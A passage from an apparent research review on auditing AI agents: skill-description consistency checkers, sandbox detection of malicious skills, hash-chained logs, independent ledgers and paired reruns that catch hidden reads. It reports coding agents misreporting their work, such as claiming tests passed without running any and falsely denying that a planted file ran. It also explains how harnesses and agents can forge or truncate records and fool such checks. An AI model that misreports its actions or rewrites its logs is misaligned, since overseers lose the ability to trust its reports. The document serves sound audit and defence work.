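*SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort the contents of a skill into declared and implemented behaviour. Each item records a condition, the thing affected, the effect and where it appears in the package. SkillConsist links related items into two graphs, one of declared behaviour and one of implemented behaviour. For each declared behaviour, it looks for a set of implemented steps that together deliver it, such as reading a mailbox, converting the messages and saving them. It also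 looks for a declaration of every implemented behaviour that an agent can trigger and that has a visible effect.

The search can find three kinds of fault: a declaration that the implementation contradicts, a promised feature that is never implemented, or an undeclared behaviour. One test skill is described as synchronising email, but its package scans local email files and forwards them to an outside address.

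SkillConsist reports a counterpart as missing only after searching everywhere it could be, and otherwise leaves the case undecided. When Meng and colleagues switched this rule off, false reports rose from 278 to 5,039.

The evaluation of SkillConsist covered 633 skills, made up of the 500 most downloaded from the public registry ClawHub and 133 from Skill-Inject, a collection built to study attacks. Reviewers judged 319 inconsistent and 314 consistent. SkillConsist found 284 of the inconsistent skills and wrongly flagged 43 of the consistent ones, for a precision of 86.85% and a recall of 89.03%.

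SkillConsist was much weaker at identifying the fault, correctly locating 257 of the 442 faults that reviewers had marked. For 160 of the 185 it missed, it had retrieved the relevant passages but failed to match them properly. An auditor can use it to choose which skills to read, but cannot rely on it to list every fault.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about undeclared effects. Only 41 of its 442 faults were undeclared behaviour, compared with 218 unkept promises and 183 contradictions. When Meng and colleagues reviewed the detection errors, they counted 46 false reports of undeclared behaviour, more than the real cases in the benchmark.

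### Coarse descriptions, mistakes and malice

Estimates of how many skills have undeclared behaviour depend heavily on how much detail a description must contain. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) compared 49,943 skills against a list of 29 capabilities, such as deleting files or sending data over the network, and found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of them. *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,556 skills that contain code. Two reviewers independently confirmed security-related behaviour beyond the description in only 9.4% of those skills.

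The two studies examined skills from different collections and used different definitions. Wu and colleagues also counted capabilities that a skill declares but never uses, while He and colleagues did not. He and colleagues also excluded descriptions that were only less detailed than the code, which applied to another 24.3% of skills. For example, if a description promises a summary report and the code writes output/report.json, they do not count the file as undeclared, because a reader could reasonably expect it. The 9.4% figure is the better guide to how often a skill does something its user would not expect.

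Undeclared behaviour often has an innocent cause. Developers change the code and forget to update the description, or they describe features they plan to add. Wang and colleagues studied 10,831 MCP servers and call this habit "Code-First, Description-Last". More than 3,000 of the servers had descriptions that gave the wrong meaning for an input.

Wu and colleagues tried to measure intent with a classifier that combines fixed rules and a language model. It attributed 81.1% of the mismatches to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent. The oversight figure includes 8,004 cases that the classifier could not resolve, and the study's human reviewers did not check the intent labels. Unused declarations also inflate the oversight figure, because a rule labels most of them harmless. Even if every hostile label belonged to an undeclared capability, only about 31% of undeclared capabilities would be labeled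 hostile. The rules also affect some of the category rates. Wu and colleagues report that 96% of undeclared instructions to control the agent were hostile, but the classifier's first rule labels any such instruction hostile.

### Running skills in a sandbox

An auditor can also run a skill and record its effects. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, did this to detect malicious skills. They gave each skill to an agent, Claude Opus 4.8, in an isolated container for up to 300 seconds. They recorded system calls with strace and network traffic with tcpdump, and compared the contents of three directories before and after the run.

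The agent was instructed not to use real credentials, send data out or run unknown code from the internet. When a skill required any of these actions, the agent skipped that action and recorded the refusal. A group of other language models then judged whether the skill was malicious, based on the results, the skill's text and matches from 58,674 pattern-matching rules.

Truong-Le and colleagues tuned the system on 560 skills and tested it on another 140 (80 malicious and 60 benign). They repeated the test with different kinds of evidence to see what each added.

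| Evidence given to the models | Malicious skills found (of 80) | Benign skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's text and code | 54 | 21 |
| The same, with rule matches | 28 | 3 |
| The same, with sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 |
| All three | 68 | 5 |

Cisco's open-source skill scanner found 73 of the malicious skills but also flagged 33 of the benign ones. With its optional language model switched on, it found 68 of the malicious skills and flagged 40 of the benign ones.

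The sandbox evidence helped most, but not all of it recorded real effects. It included notes by the agent, Claude Opus 4.8, on instructions it had refused, and a dangerous instruction could count heavily even though nobody had carried it out. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agent's own reading of the skill, and the test cannot separate this from the effect of the recorded system calls and network traffic.

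The choice of skills may also have favoured the sandbox. Half of the malicious skills in the full collection came from *MalSkillBench* (2026), which includes a generated skill only if a sandbox run confirmed at least one of its expected behaviours. Skills that do nothing malicious in a sandbox are therefore probably rarer in the test than among real attacks.

In one of the five false alarms, the verdict did not match the recorded evidence. The skill research-lookup includes instructions for users to install a vendor's program with a command that downloads and runs a script, and it uses an access key for the service it queries. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35 for malicious behaviour, but the models gave it a final score of 92 and classified it as malware.

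### Code reading and sandbox runs compared

DCIChecker and SkillConsist check for inconsistency, while the sandbox system checks for malice. A weather tool that secretly keeps a history might be inconsistent but harmless, so the results below can't be used to rank the three systems.

| System | Looks for | Test set | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Inconsistent tools | 400 real tools | 192 of 197 | 8 of 203 |
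| SkillConsist | Inconsistent skills | 633 skills | 284 of 319 | 43 of 314 |
| Sandbox system of Truong-Le and colleagues | Malicious skills | 140 skills | 68 of 80 | 5 of 60 |

Reading code can reveal side effects in code paths that no test has triggered. Suppose the weather tool updates a profile only when the user has signed in. DCIChecker would show the model that branch along with the rest of the code. A sandbox run without an account would not reach that branch, but it would record the new history file and the connection to the analytics service.

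But a model can misjudge the code it reads. Wu and colleagues describe a skill for editing presentations with one disguised line in a 38-kilobyte script. When decoded, the line gives an outsider control of the machine and tries to reconnect every 30 seconds. Two language models received the skill and a list of its suspicious features, and both classified it as safe, one on the grounds that the skill needed these features for its normal work. A fixed rule caught the line because the line decodes hidden text and runs it. Running the script in a sandbox would probably have recorded the outgoing connection despite the disguise.

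*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared a sandbox with a code analyser on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. The sandbox flagged all nine, while the code analyser missed the seven written in JavaScript. Those misses probably reflect the languages that particular analyser could handle more than the limits of code analysis in general. The test set included no safe servers, so the comparison could not measure the rate of false alarms.

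*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a system that plants recognisable values in files and environment variables and checks whether they appear in a tool's replies. Many tools are hard to run, and SandScope completed even a shallow scan for only 35 of 100 MCP projects. When it chooses tools to test in more depth, it avoids those with words such as "delete", "write" or "install" in their names or descriptions. This makes the scan safer but leaves out many of the tools most likely to have side effects.

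Sandbox results still require judgement. A trace may show a connection to an analytics company, but someone has to decide whether the tool's English description covers it. An action can also clearly match the description and still be unacceptable. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) notes that a description can state that a tool handles local files without specifying which directories are allowed, so the tool could read a file of passwords and still be consistent with its description. The paper's system therefore infers a policy for each tool, uses code analysis to find suspicious file operations, and then runs them with fake credentials to see what comes back.

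Shi and colleagues recommend that tools declare their side effects in a structured format as well as in prose. If the weather tool had to list the files it writes and the hosts it contacts, software could compare that list with a trace, much as BuildFS does for builds, without needing a model to interpret the description.

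## Tests of whether agent records are complete and true

An auditor who checks a declaration against a record of the run needs that record to be accurate. For an AI agent, the record is usually a log that the harness writes about its own work. The harness may omit entries or write false ones, through a fault or by design, and the log can still look complete. Software can seal a log so that later changes are detectable, but finding entries that were false or missing from the start requires a second record of the same run. Researchers tested that approach on coding agents in 2026.

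### How a hash chain works

A seal is a hash chain or signature that shows whether a record has changed since the software wrote it. In a hash chain, each entry has a digest computed from its own text and the digest of the entry before it. Suppose an agent works on the evaluation stage described earlier, and its harness writes three entries. (The four-character digests are invented, and real ones are much longer.)

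| Entry | Text | Previous digest | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ran evaluate.py: score 0.60 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Set AVERAGING to "micro" | 7c1e | b409 |
| 3 | Ran evaluate.py: score 0.92 | b409 | 52fa |

To verify the log, software recomputes every digest from the start. If someone later changes the score in entry 1 to 0.90, the text no longer produces 7c1e. If they also replace 7c1e with the new digest, entry 2 fails the check, because its digest depends on the old one. To hide the edit, they must recompute all three digests, which changes the last one, 52fa. Anyone who has kept a copy of 52fa can see that the log has changed.

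But if the harness never writes entries 1 and 2, the log begins with the score of 0.92 and the chain still verifies. It also verifies if the harness writes 0.92 in entry 1 when the score was 0.60. A digest depends only on the text the harness wrote. In both cases, the reader would not learn that the model failed before the agent changed a setting.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a small Python library that keeps such a log for AI-assisted work in fields such as auditing and finance. It records source documents, data transformations, model outputs and human sign-offs in one chain. Each event's digest covers its content, its position and the previous digest. In 2,000 randomised trials, 500 each of editing, reordering, deleting and inserting events, verification detected the tampering every time. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and checking a log of 100,000 events took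 1.2 seconds, so speed is rarely a reason to omit the seal.

Nakrani explains that a deletion breaks the link to the event that follows, but the last event has nothing after it. *BioFirewall* (2026) notes that cutting entries off the end of a valid chain leaves a chain that is still valid. A verifier can detect the cut only with a final digest or a count of entries kept somewhere else. AuditWeave does not yet store its latest digest elsewhere, so anyone who controls the storage could also rewrite the whole chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes its digests on a blockchain to prevent this. Neither AuditWeave nor Agent Flight Recorder checks that the log is complete. Nakrani assumes honest recording, and *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

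*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves that seals on a party's own log entries cannot establish that the log is complete. Suppose a rule forbids an agent from sending data out. The agent might obey the rule, or it might break it and its operator might leave that action out of the log. The operator would submit the same entries with the same valid seals in both cases, so an auditor could not determine from them whether the agent obeyed. A single authenticated entry can prove that the agent broke the rule, but proving that it didn't requires independent records in which any violation would have appeared.

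Some gaps in agent records are accidental. In tests for *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a log lost 9.66% of its entries when two programs wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) proposes refusing permission for an action until its entry is safely stored. This prevents missing entries for actions that need the permission, but not for actions that can bypass it, and it doesn't ensure that the entries are true.

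### The records that harnesses keep

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested whether someone who was not present at a run can check the record of it. They first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework wrote it, and in one case also computed a checksum for it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

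A language model made these judgements and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework with a checkable record. Two people re-judged 33 of the audit's verdicts on other properties and agreed with the first model on 26, just short of the 80% standard the researchers had set. People also reviewed the one verdict on records that the two models disagreed about, for the coding assistant aider, and agreed with the first model. Only the two models judged the other 15 verdicts on records, by reading code. The audit excluded harnesses without public source code, such as Claude Code.

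Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to aider's record and falsified the record as it was being written. In 14 runs, the record left out the model's reply. In another 14, it included a statement that every test passed, which the model had never made. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, left gaps in its records even in unmodified runs. In 28 such runs with GPT-5.5, 19 records lacked at least one tool call that the model had made, and 37 of 412 calls were missing in total. Of the missing calls, 21 came from replies with several calls. SWE-agent accepts only one call per reply, so it rejects these replies, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Another 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and the other two have no known explanation.

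SWE-agent refused nearly all of the missing calls, so they probably changed nothing on the machine. The gaps matter more to an auditor who wants to know what the model tried to do. They also vary by model, and with Claude Sonnet 5 only 4 of 28 SWE-agent records would have misled a reader. Across five harnesses and three models, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent.

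### What readers notice

A careful reader might still sense that something is wrong with a record. To test this, Dai and colleagues ran 14 coding tasks twice in each of five harnesses, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent and a seven-minute limit per run. From the 140 records they made 115 altered copies, each with one item removed, changed or added. For example, a copy might show a failing test as passing.

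The researchers refined the alterations over five rounds, until Claude Sonnet 5 could pick the altered copy from a side-by-side pair only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly better, at 61%.

Three models and 20 people then judged the copies one at a time. Three people read each copy, and the table shows their majority verdict.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged (of 115) | Clean copies flagged (of 115) |
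|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 (49%) | 6 (5%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56 (49%) | 23 (20%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 (85%) | 48 (42%) |
| Human majority | 42 (37%) | 11 (10%) |

Gemini found the most alterations, largely because it flagged so many records, including unaltered ones. If one record in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of Gemini's warnings would be correct. About half of Claude's would be correct, but Claude would miss half of the altered records.

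Every reader noticed additions more often than omissions. Claude flagged 66% of the copies with an added item and 39% of those with an item removed, and DeepSeek flagged 80% and 22%. The deliberately false aider records gave a similar result when the researchers asked outright whether each record was faithful. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both flagged the invented statement about tests more often than the missing reply, Claude all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times. However, when Claude was asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented statement as the agent's own report every time.

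The three models that read the records also overestimated how well the records supported their answers. They correctly named the programming fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given the records, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. They had to quote their evidence and say whether each quotation was corroborated, meaning that it rested on something other than the agent's own words. Claude called 87% of its quotations corroborated, but a mechanical check of where each quotation came from put the share at 69%. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek.

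Even those lower figures are too high, because they count tool output that the harness had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material the harness had not written, all of it in two files supplied by the researchers. One file contained the failing test's output from before the run, and the other contained the final changes to the code. A reader could use these files to confirm what the fault was and how the code had changed, but not what the agent had done in between.

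### Comparing the record with an independent ledger

Any harness has to exchange messages with a model and act on a machine, and a separate program can monitor both. Dai and colleagues used this to build an independent ledger, a record of the same run kept by a process the harness does not control.

1. At the model boundary, a proxy (a program that relays messages) logs every request from the harness and every reply from the model.
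2. At the environment boundary, a monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. A later version also logs exit codes, the numbers that programs return when they finish, with zero usually meaning success.
3. These entries go into a database that accepts new rows but no edits. The rows form a hash chain, and a public service timestamps the latest one.
4. Another process copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so any later edit to the file is obvious.
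5. After the run, software splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the agent, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool's output.
6. The software looks for each of the ledger's units in the record. A unit that is missing from the record is an omission.
7. It then looks for each of the record's units in the ledger. A unit that is missing from the ledger is something the harness added or changed. Dai and colleagues call this the reverse check.

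Step 6 computes L − R and step 7 computes R − L, where L is the set of units in the ledger and R is the set in the record. Suppose the harness in the three-entry example records only the final score of 0.92. The proxy has already logged the model's request to change AVERAGING and the earlier score of 0.60, which the harness sent back to the model, so both appear in L − R.

Some text, such as a note the harness writes for itself, belongs in the record but not in the ledger. The reverse check therefore needs exemptions for some record formats. Dai and colleagues define these exemptions by an entry's position in the record's structure, because a forger could imitate exempt wording.

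### How well the comparison worked

The comparison found all 28 deliberate falsehoods in the aider records, none of which the hash chain had found. Dai and colleagues then tested the comparison on records that each had one scripted alteration. The last column of the table shows the number of false alarms from the reverse check.

| Records | Alterations found | Clean records flagged |
|---|---|---|
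| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | Not measured, because the check could see the originals |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, held out | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed first | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

On the held-out records, the checks examined one record at a time with no original for comparison, as an auditor would. They found 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 changed items and 38 of 43 additions. The number of false alarms is open to dispute because it depends on which exemptions are allowed. With only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand, the reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean records, or 32%. Most of these alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run often never goes back to the model, so it never passes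 through the proxy. The researchers had exempted such outputs for one record format, and after reading the held-out records they extended the exemption to two more. With that extension and two further exemptions, one each for records from the harnesses aider and cline, the number of false alarms fell to 1.

The exemption makes sense because the missing match has an innocent cause. But a rule that is adjusted after someone reads a set of records will naturally do well on those records, so the figure of 1 is a poor guide to performance on new ones. An auditor using the original rules would have investigated 37 records needlessly.

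For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before any of the records existed. The reverse check raised no false alarms on 84 clean records, though if the records are independent, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.5% (a 95% upper bound). The check also flagged all 199 clean records that the researchers compared with the ledger of a different run, so the rules were not simply too lenient.

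The search for omissions reported gaps in 15 of the 84 clean records, but all of them were tool calls that SWE-agent had actually dropped. It found 15 of the 19 records with such gaps, a lower detection rate than for the scripted omissions, of which it found 29 of 30.

The results for cline and opencode, the two harnesses added later, include a correction. The researchers' preregistered scoring script could not properly read opencode's database export, so it credited the checks with catching only 3 of 8 omissions. After the researchers decoded the export, the count was 8 of 8. Without the correction, the total for the two harnesses would be 47 of 56.

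Dai and colleagues also gave a model the rules and asked it to write false entries that would pass. The original check caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. All 35 that passed exploited the same weakness, which the researchers repaired after the first round. The repaired check caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original check had passed.

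### A lie that only the environment side caught

A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues modified mini-swe-agent, a small research harness, to change a failing test's output to a pass before it reached the model or the record. The proxy logged the false result as the harness sent it to the model, so the record and the model side of the ledger agreed.

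The environment had logged the test process's exit code, which showed a failure. The altered result appeared in 11 of 14 runs, and comparing exit codes with the record detected it in all 11. The same comparison flagged none of the 14 ordinary runs.

Despite the false results, the agent fixed the programming fault in 12 of the 14 runs. In the other two, Claude correctly judged from the record alone that the fault remained, but changed its answer to "fixed" both times when it also had the ledger. Two cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate the risk of giving a ledger to a reader instead of comparing it mechanically. In the Claude Sonnet 5 runs, adding the ledger to the record changed the share of faults that each model reader named by at most about two percentage points.

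### What the ledger cannot settle

The final tool output of a run is hard to verify if the harness never sends it to the model, because the environment side then has only the exit code of the program that produced it. In the GPT-5.5 runs on the first three harnesses, the checks missed only one changed item, a final output in which "failed" had become "passed". The exit code could reveal such a change, but not a false number in a report from a program that finished normally. The reverse check also does not cover the prompts that a harness writes, because nothing outside the harness can confirm them.

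A dishonest operator is harder to guard against, because the party that runs the proxy and the database could rewrite the ledger and recompute its chain, although the public timestamps would limit when. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. For cline and opencode, the provider returned copies of only 72% and 74% of calls. The provider's copies also cover only model calls, so nobody outside the operator's control can confirm the entries about processes and files. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold the signing key for research results, for a similar reason.

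The ledger also depends on the harness having no other route to a model. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could reach the network only through the proxy, and no connection bypassed it. An agent that browses the web or calls outside services would need looser network restrictions, which these runs did not test. All the tasks were short programming jobs, and an agent that works for days would produce far longer records. In principle, the storage needed is only 1.08 times the size of the harness's record, but the researchers' system used 2.78 times.

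The environment side logs processes and file changes but not file reads, so it can also miss undeclared inputs. If an agent ran evaluate.py and the script read thresholds.yaml, the ledger would contain the command and the new scores.json, but no entry for thresholds.yaml unless its name or contents also passed between the harness and the model. An auditor would need a system-call trace to find that read.

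### What agents leave out of their final reports

A complete and accurate ledger can still contain false statements by the model, because it shows only that the model made them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares coding agents' final reports with the logs of the same sessions. In one session, the agent reported that all tests passed, but the log showed that it had never run a test. The only commands among its twelve logged actions searched the text of the test files.

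In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied what agents report after running code they were not meant to run. When a Python program imports a module, Python may look in the working directory before its standard library, so a local file with the same name as a library module can load instead. This is called module shadowing. The local file is an undeclared input because neither the task nor the program's code mentions it.

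The researchers gave 15 models a simple data-processing task in a folder that contained such a file. If the file ran, it wrote a harmless marker to the disk. In half of the trials, the file replaced a module that the agent's own code would typically import. In the other half, it replaced a module that other libraries import, so the file could run even if the agent never named that module. Each model had three trials in each condition, 90 in total. A monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file that appeared, changed or disappeared. The researchers counted the planted file as having run only if the monitor's log was consistent with the agent's commands.

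The planted file ran in 62 of the 90 trials. It ran in 23 of 45 when the agent's own code would typically import the module, and in 39 of 45 when another library would. In 80 trials, the agent read the file before it had run, and it later ran in 59 of those. The file ran less often when the agent had explicitly recognised beforehand that it shadowed the module, but it still ran in 10 of those 29 trials. In one of the 10, the agent wrote that it should not run the file, then used a library that loaded it.

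The file ran in 62 trials, and in 49 of them the final report did not mention the issue. Three of the 13 reports that did mention it said the file had never run, although the monitor had recorded it running 2, 6 and 19 times.

Many agents noticed the problem but left it out of the final report. In 46 of the 62 trials, the agent wrote at some point that the file had a side effect or looked suspicious, or showed awareness in some other way. This doesn't establish that the agents were hiding anything, since an agent asked for a data summary may consider the file irrelevant, and the prompt did not ask for a security report. Whatever the reason, the auditor gets a report that omits code that affected the run.

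The files left at the end could also be misleading. In 10 of the 62 trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. In another trial, the planted file never ran, but the agent saved its own report under the marker's name, so checking only whether the marker existed would have raised a false alarm. The external monitor's history of changes resolved all these cases.

The trials used only one harness, mini-swe-agent, in a virtual machine with few libraries and no network. Some agents may have suspected a test, and three trials per condition are too few to rank the models. Overall rates could be quite different in ordinary work. The 49 silent reports and three false denials are still clear evidence that a final report cannot establish which code ran.

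### Transcripts that an agent can rewrite

An agent may be able to edit the session transcript that an auditor would use to check its final report. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, three coding agents that store their transcripts in ordinary files on the user's machine. With permission checks switched off, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because an unrelated filter rejected the form of the command.

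All three agents also trusted a saved transcript when they resumed a session. When the researchers added a false entry to the file, each agent treated it as a message from the user in all eight runs. A forged transcript can therefore mislead an auditor about past work and influence what the agent does next.

In the rewriting test, a script, not a model, issued the commands, so the test shows what the software permits but does not estimate how often a model would alter its own transcript. Li and colleagues recommend keeping an append-only log of every tool call outside the agent.

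Some systems keep a second log that an investigator can compare with the transcript. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw, an open-source agent that writes separate log files, and notes that a tool call present in those files but missing from the transcript can suggest tampering. A gap may also come from an ordinary fault, as with SWE-agent's dropped calls. If an agent can edit both the logs and the transcript, a match between them is weak evidence that either is accurate.

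### Checking an agent's account against intercepted tool calls

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose comparing the agent's own account with calls that other software intercepts. In their design, the agent records each step as it works, including why it took the step, which tool it used and what it concluded. Three other logs cover the same session:

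- a wrapper around each MCP server records every request to a tool and every response;
- a hook in the command shell records each command before it runs;
- a file monitor records which files appear, change or disappear.

The agent can read these logs but cannot change them. After the session, a separate program checks them against the agent's account. An intercepted call that the agent didn't report is a hidden action, and a reported call that was never intercepted is a fabricated one. For the calls that match, the program also compares the tool's name and its inputs. Vispute and Kadam give the example of an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its request named Ashburn. Comparing tool names alone would miss this, because the agent did run a search.

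An auditor can reconstruct an agent's action only if the log includes its inputs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that records a database call but omits the query and the result, which leaves too little detail for an auditor to reconstruct the call.

The program summarises each session in a fidelity score between 0 and 1, based on the rates of hidden, fabricated and mismatched calls. A single score can obscure a serious omission. If an agent makes 100 calls and fails to report only the one that uploads a customer database, it has reported 99% of its calls. An auditor would need the list of mismatches as well as the score.

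The three logs also miss some information. The shell hook records that the agent started a Python script, but the script can then read files or open network connections without issuing another shell command. The file monitor does not record reads. The comparison can show that the agent searched Ashburn, but it can't confirm the agent's stated reason. Vispute and Kadam give a plan for evaluating the design but no measured results, so its error rates are unknown.

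## Experiments that expose hidden reads and hidden parameters

Some influences, such as the environment variable AVERAGING in the evaluation stage, leave no event in a trace. An auditor can still find them by changing one hidden factor, keeping everything visible fixed, and rerunning the program to see whether the result changes.

For the evaluation stage, three runs are enough.

1. The auditor runs the stage as it stands, with AVERAGING set to "micro". The score is 0.92.
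2. They run it again without changing anything. The score is still 0.92, so chance variation is unlikely to explain a later difference.
3. They keep the same files, code, command and random seed (the number that starts a program's random number generator) and set AVERAGING to "macro". The score is 0.60.

Only AVERAGING differed in the third run, so it belongs to D\*, the set of inputs that can change the result. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla used the same three-run pattern on DVC stages, but the factor they changed was a whole commit.

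An unchanged score is harder to interpret. If "micro" is also the default in the code, deleting AVERAGING will have no effect. If metrics.py also accepts "weighted", which averages the two classes' accuracies in proportion to their size, switching to it gives 0.9 × 1.00 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.92, the same score as before. An auditor who tried only these two changes would wrongly conclude that the variable doesn't matter.

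If the auditor doesn't know which variable to suspect, they can change all the optional ones at once. If the score changes, they can test half of the variables, then half of the group responsible, and so on. When the program starts with 64 optional variables and only one affects the score, six rounds of halving will identify it.

### A router that reads the answer key

*CascadeLedger* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to cascades, which send each question to a small language model first and call a large one only when the small model's answer looks doubtful. A program called the router makes that choice. In the main version, the router can also call a verifier to check the small model's answer. A call to the small model costs 4 units, the verifier 2 and the large model 12.

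Researchers compare routers by accuracy and cost, and the program that runs the comparison usually has the answer key available for scoring. A router that reads the key, by mistake or by design, can stop early whenever the small model's answer is right. Suppose the small model answers 42 to a maths question, the key also has 42, and the router stops. The log contains one call, one charge of 4 units and a final answer that matches the small model's. The charges add up and nothing in the log looks wrong, because the router read the key from memory without recording the read.

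To test the router, the auditor reruns the decision with the key changed from 42 to 45, keeping the question, the small model's answer and stated confidence, the remaining budget and the random draws the same. The router will stop again if it uses only the information it has spent budget to obtain, but it may call the large model if it also reads the key.

Hu and colleagues call the requirement counterfactual prefix non-interference, where the prefix is the part of the run up to a given decision. Let s be everything the router may legitimately see at that point, r the random draws, and h and h′ two versions of the hidden information. The router's action π must satisfy

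π(s, h, r) = π(s, h′, r)

until the run legitimately reveals something on which h and h′ differ. The hidden information includes the answer key and the outputs of any model the router has not yet paid for.

An auditor who sees only totals, such as the final answer, the number of calls and the cost, cannot detect a violation. The proof takes two lines:

- Write Φ(T) for the totals of a run T. The auditor's verdict depends on nothing else, so it is some function g(Φ(T)).
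- If an honest run T and a cheating run T′ have the same totals, then g(Φ(T)) = g(Φ(T′)), and both get the same verdict.

Such pairs are easy to construct. An honest router might stop at 42 because the small model's confidence was high, while a cheating router might stop there because the answer matched the key. Both would show one call, 4 units and a correct answer.

### CascadeLedger's results

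Hu and colleagues' audit system, CascadeLedger, first checks each log against eight rules. For example, every answer the router read must correspond to a paid call, and the remaining budget must equal the starting budget minus the charges. These checks found 99.83% of the planted faults that left evidence in the log, but none of the unlogged hidden reads. Adding the paired runs raised detection of the hidden reads to 99.82%, with no false positives on clean runs.

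The design largely explains the absence of false positives. If a router uses only visible information and both runs have the same random draws, it makes the same choice in both. When the researchers let each run draw its own random numbers, 7.86% of clean pairs diverged. Giving both runs the same starting seed doesn't always prevent this, because one extra draw early in a run shifts all the later ones. CascadeLedger therefore matches the draws individually, by question, decision and position.

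Hu and colleagues then planted less direct influences. The table shows the share that the audit detected.

| How the router used hidden information | One factor changed at a time | Pairs of factors changed too |
|---|---|---|
| Read it directly | 99.84% | 99.86% |
| Used one bit derived from the answer key | 99.61% | 99.64% |
| Used a summary of an answer it had not paid for | 99.48% | 99.52% |
| Read it early and acted on it later | 99.47% | 99.51% |
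| Acted on it only some of the time, at random | 97.13% | 97.46% |
| Acted only on two factors in combination | 0% | 99.29% |

Random influences are harder to find because a pair of runs doesn't expose them when the random draw makes the router ignore what it read. To find delayed influences, the auditor has to continue both runs past the first decision.

An auditor who changes one factor at a time will miss influences that appear only when two factors change together. For example, a router might stop if the small model's answer matches either the answer key or the large model's stored answer. On a question where all three agree, the router's behaviour changes only if the auditor changes both the key and the stored answer. Testing every pair is practical for a cascade with four kinds of hidden information, which form six pairs, but a program with 40 environment variables has 780 pairs and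 9,880 triples.

The full audit ran each decision sequence 8.6 times on average, counting the original. This took under 11 milliseconds for 95% of sequences because it used stored model answers. Testing only a sample of the decisions cut the average to 5.4 runs and found 98.36% of the planted faults, compared with 99.83% for the full audit.

Hu and colleagues also measured how often a fault would have misled someone comparing two routers. They decided in advance that one router beats another if it costs less and its accuracy is within a set margin. They then planted faults in 2,304 comparisons and recomputed each one from the stored answers. The conclusion changed in 784 of them (34.03%). Hidden reads changed it in 35% of cases, and faults that combined hidden reads with false budgets in 40%. Because the faults were planted deliberately, these rates don't indicate how many published comparisons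 are wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from planted faults, but one test used 128 real faults from the issue and change histories of eight software projects. The full audit detected 127 of them, and the log checks alone detected 100. The 128 faults had only 14 distinct root causes, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests.

Like the sealed logs described earlier, the audit relies on an honest recorder. The paired runs test only the factors someone thought to vary. A router that took its answers from a file left by an earlier experiment would pass, because none of the tests changes that file. The auditor also needs a copy of the router to run repeatedly on stored answers, and an outside company may not provide one.

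### Planting changes to test a project's safeguards

Deliberate changes can also show whether a project's own tests would notice an altered setting. Shulepov (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Reproducibility Safeguards in Machine Learning Research Software*, made one small change at a time to public research code and then ran a check that the project already had. There were four kinds of change:

- adding 1 to a random seed;
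- allowing newer versions of a package that the project had fixed at one version;
- switching off stratification, which keeps the proportions of each class equal when a program splits data for training and testing;
- adding 1 to the number of folds in cross-validation, which trains and tests a model on several different splits of the data.

Shulepov selected 39 cases and specified the code version, the change and the check for each before running any of them. Only 13 could run at first. Repairing the software environment, without editing the source code, brought the total to 24. In one of these, the same package version was installed despite the looser package rule, so nothing had really changed.

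| Change | Cases where the check noticed |
|---|---|
| Random seed | 0 of 8 |
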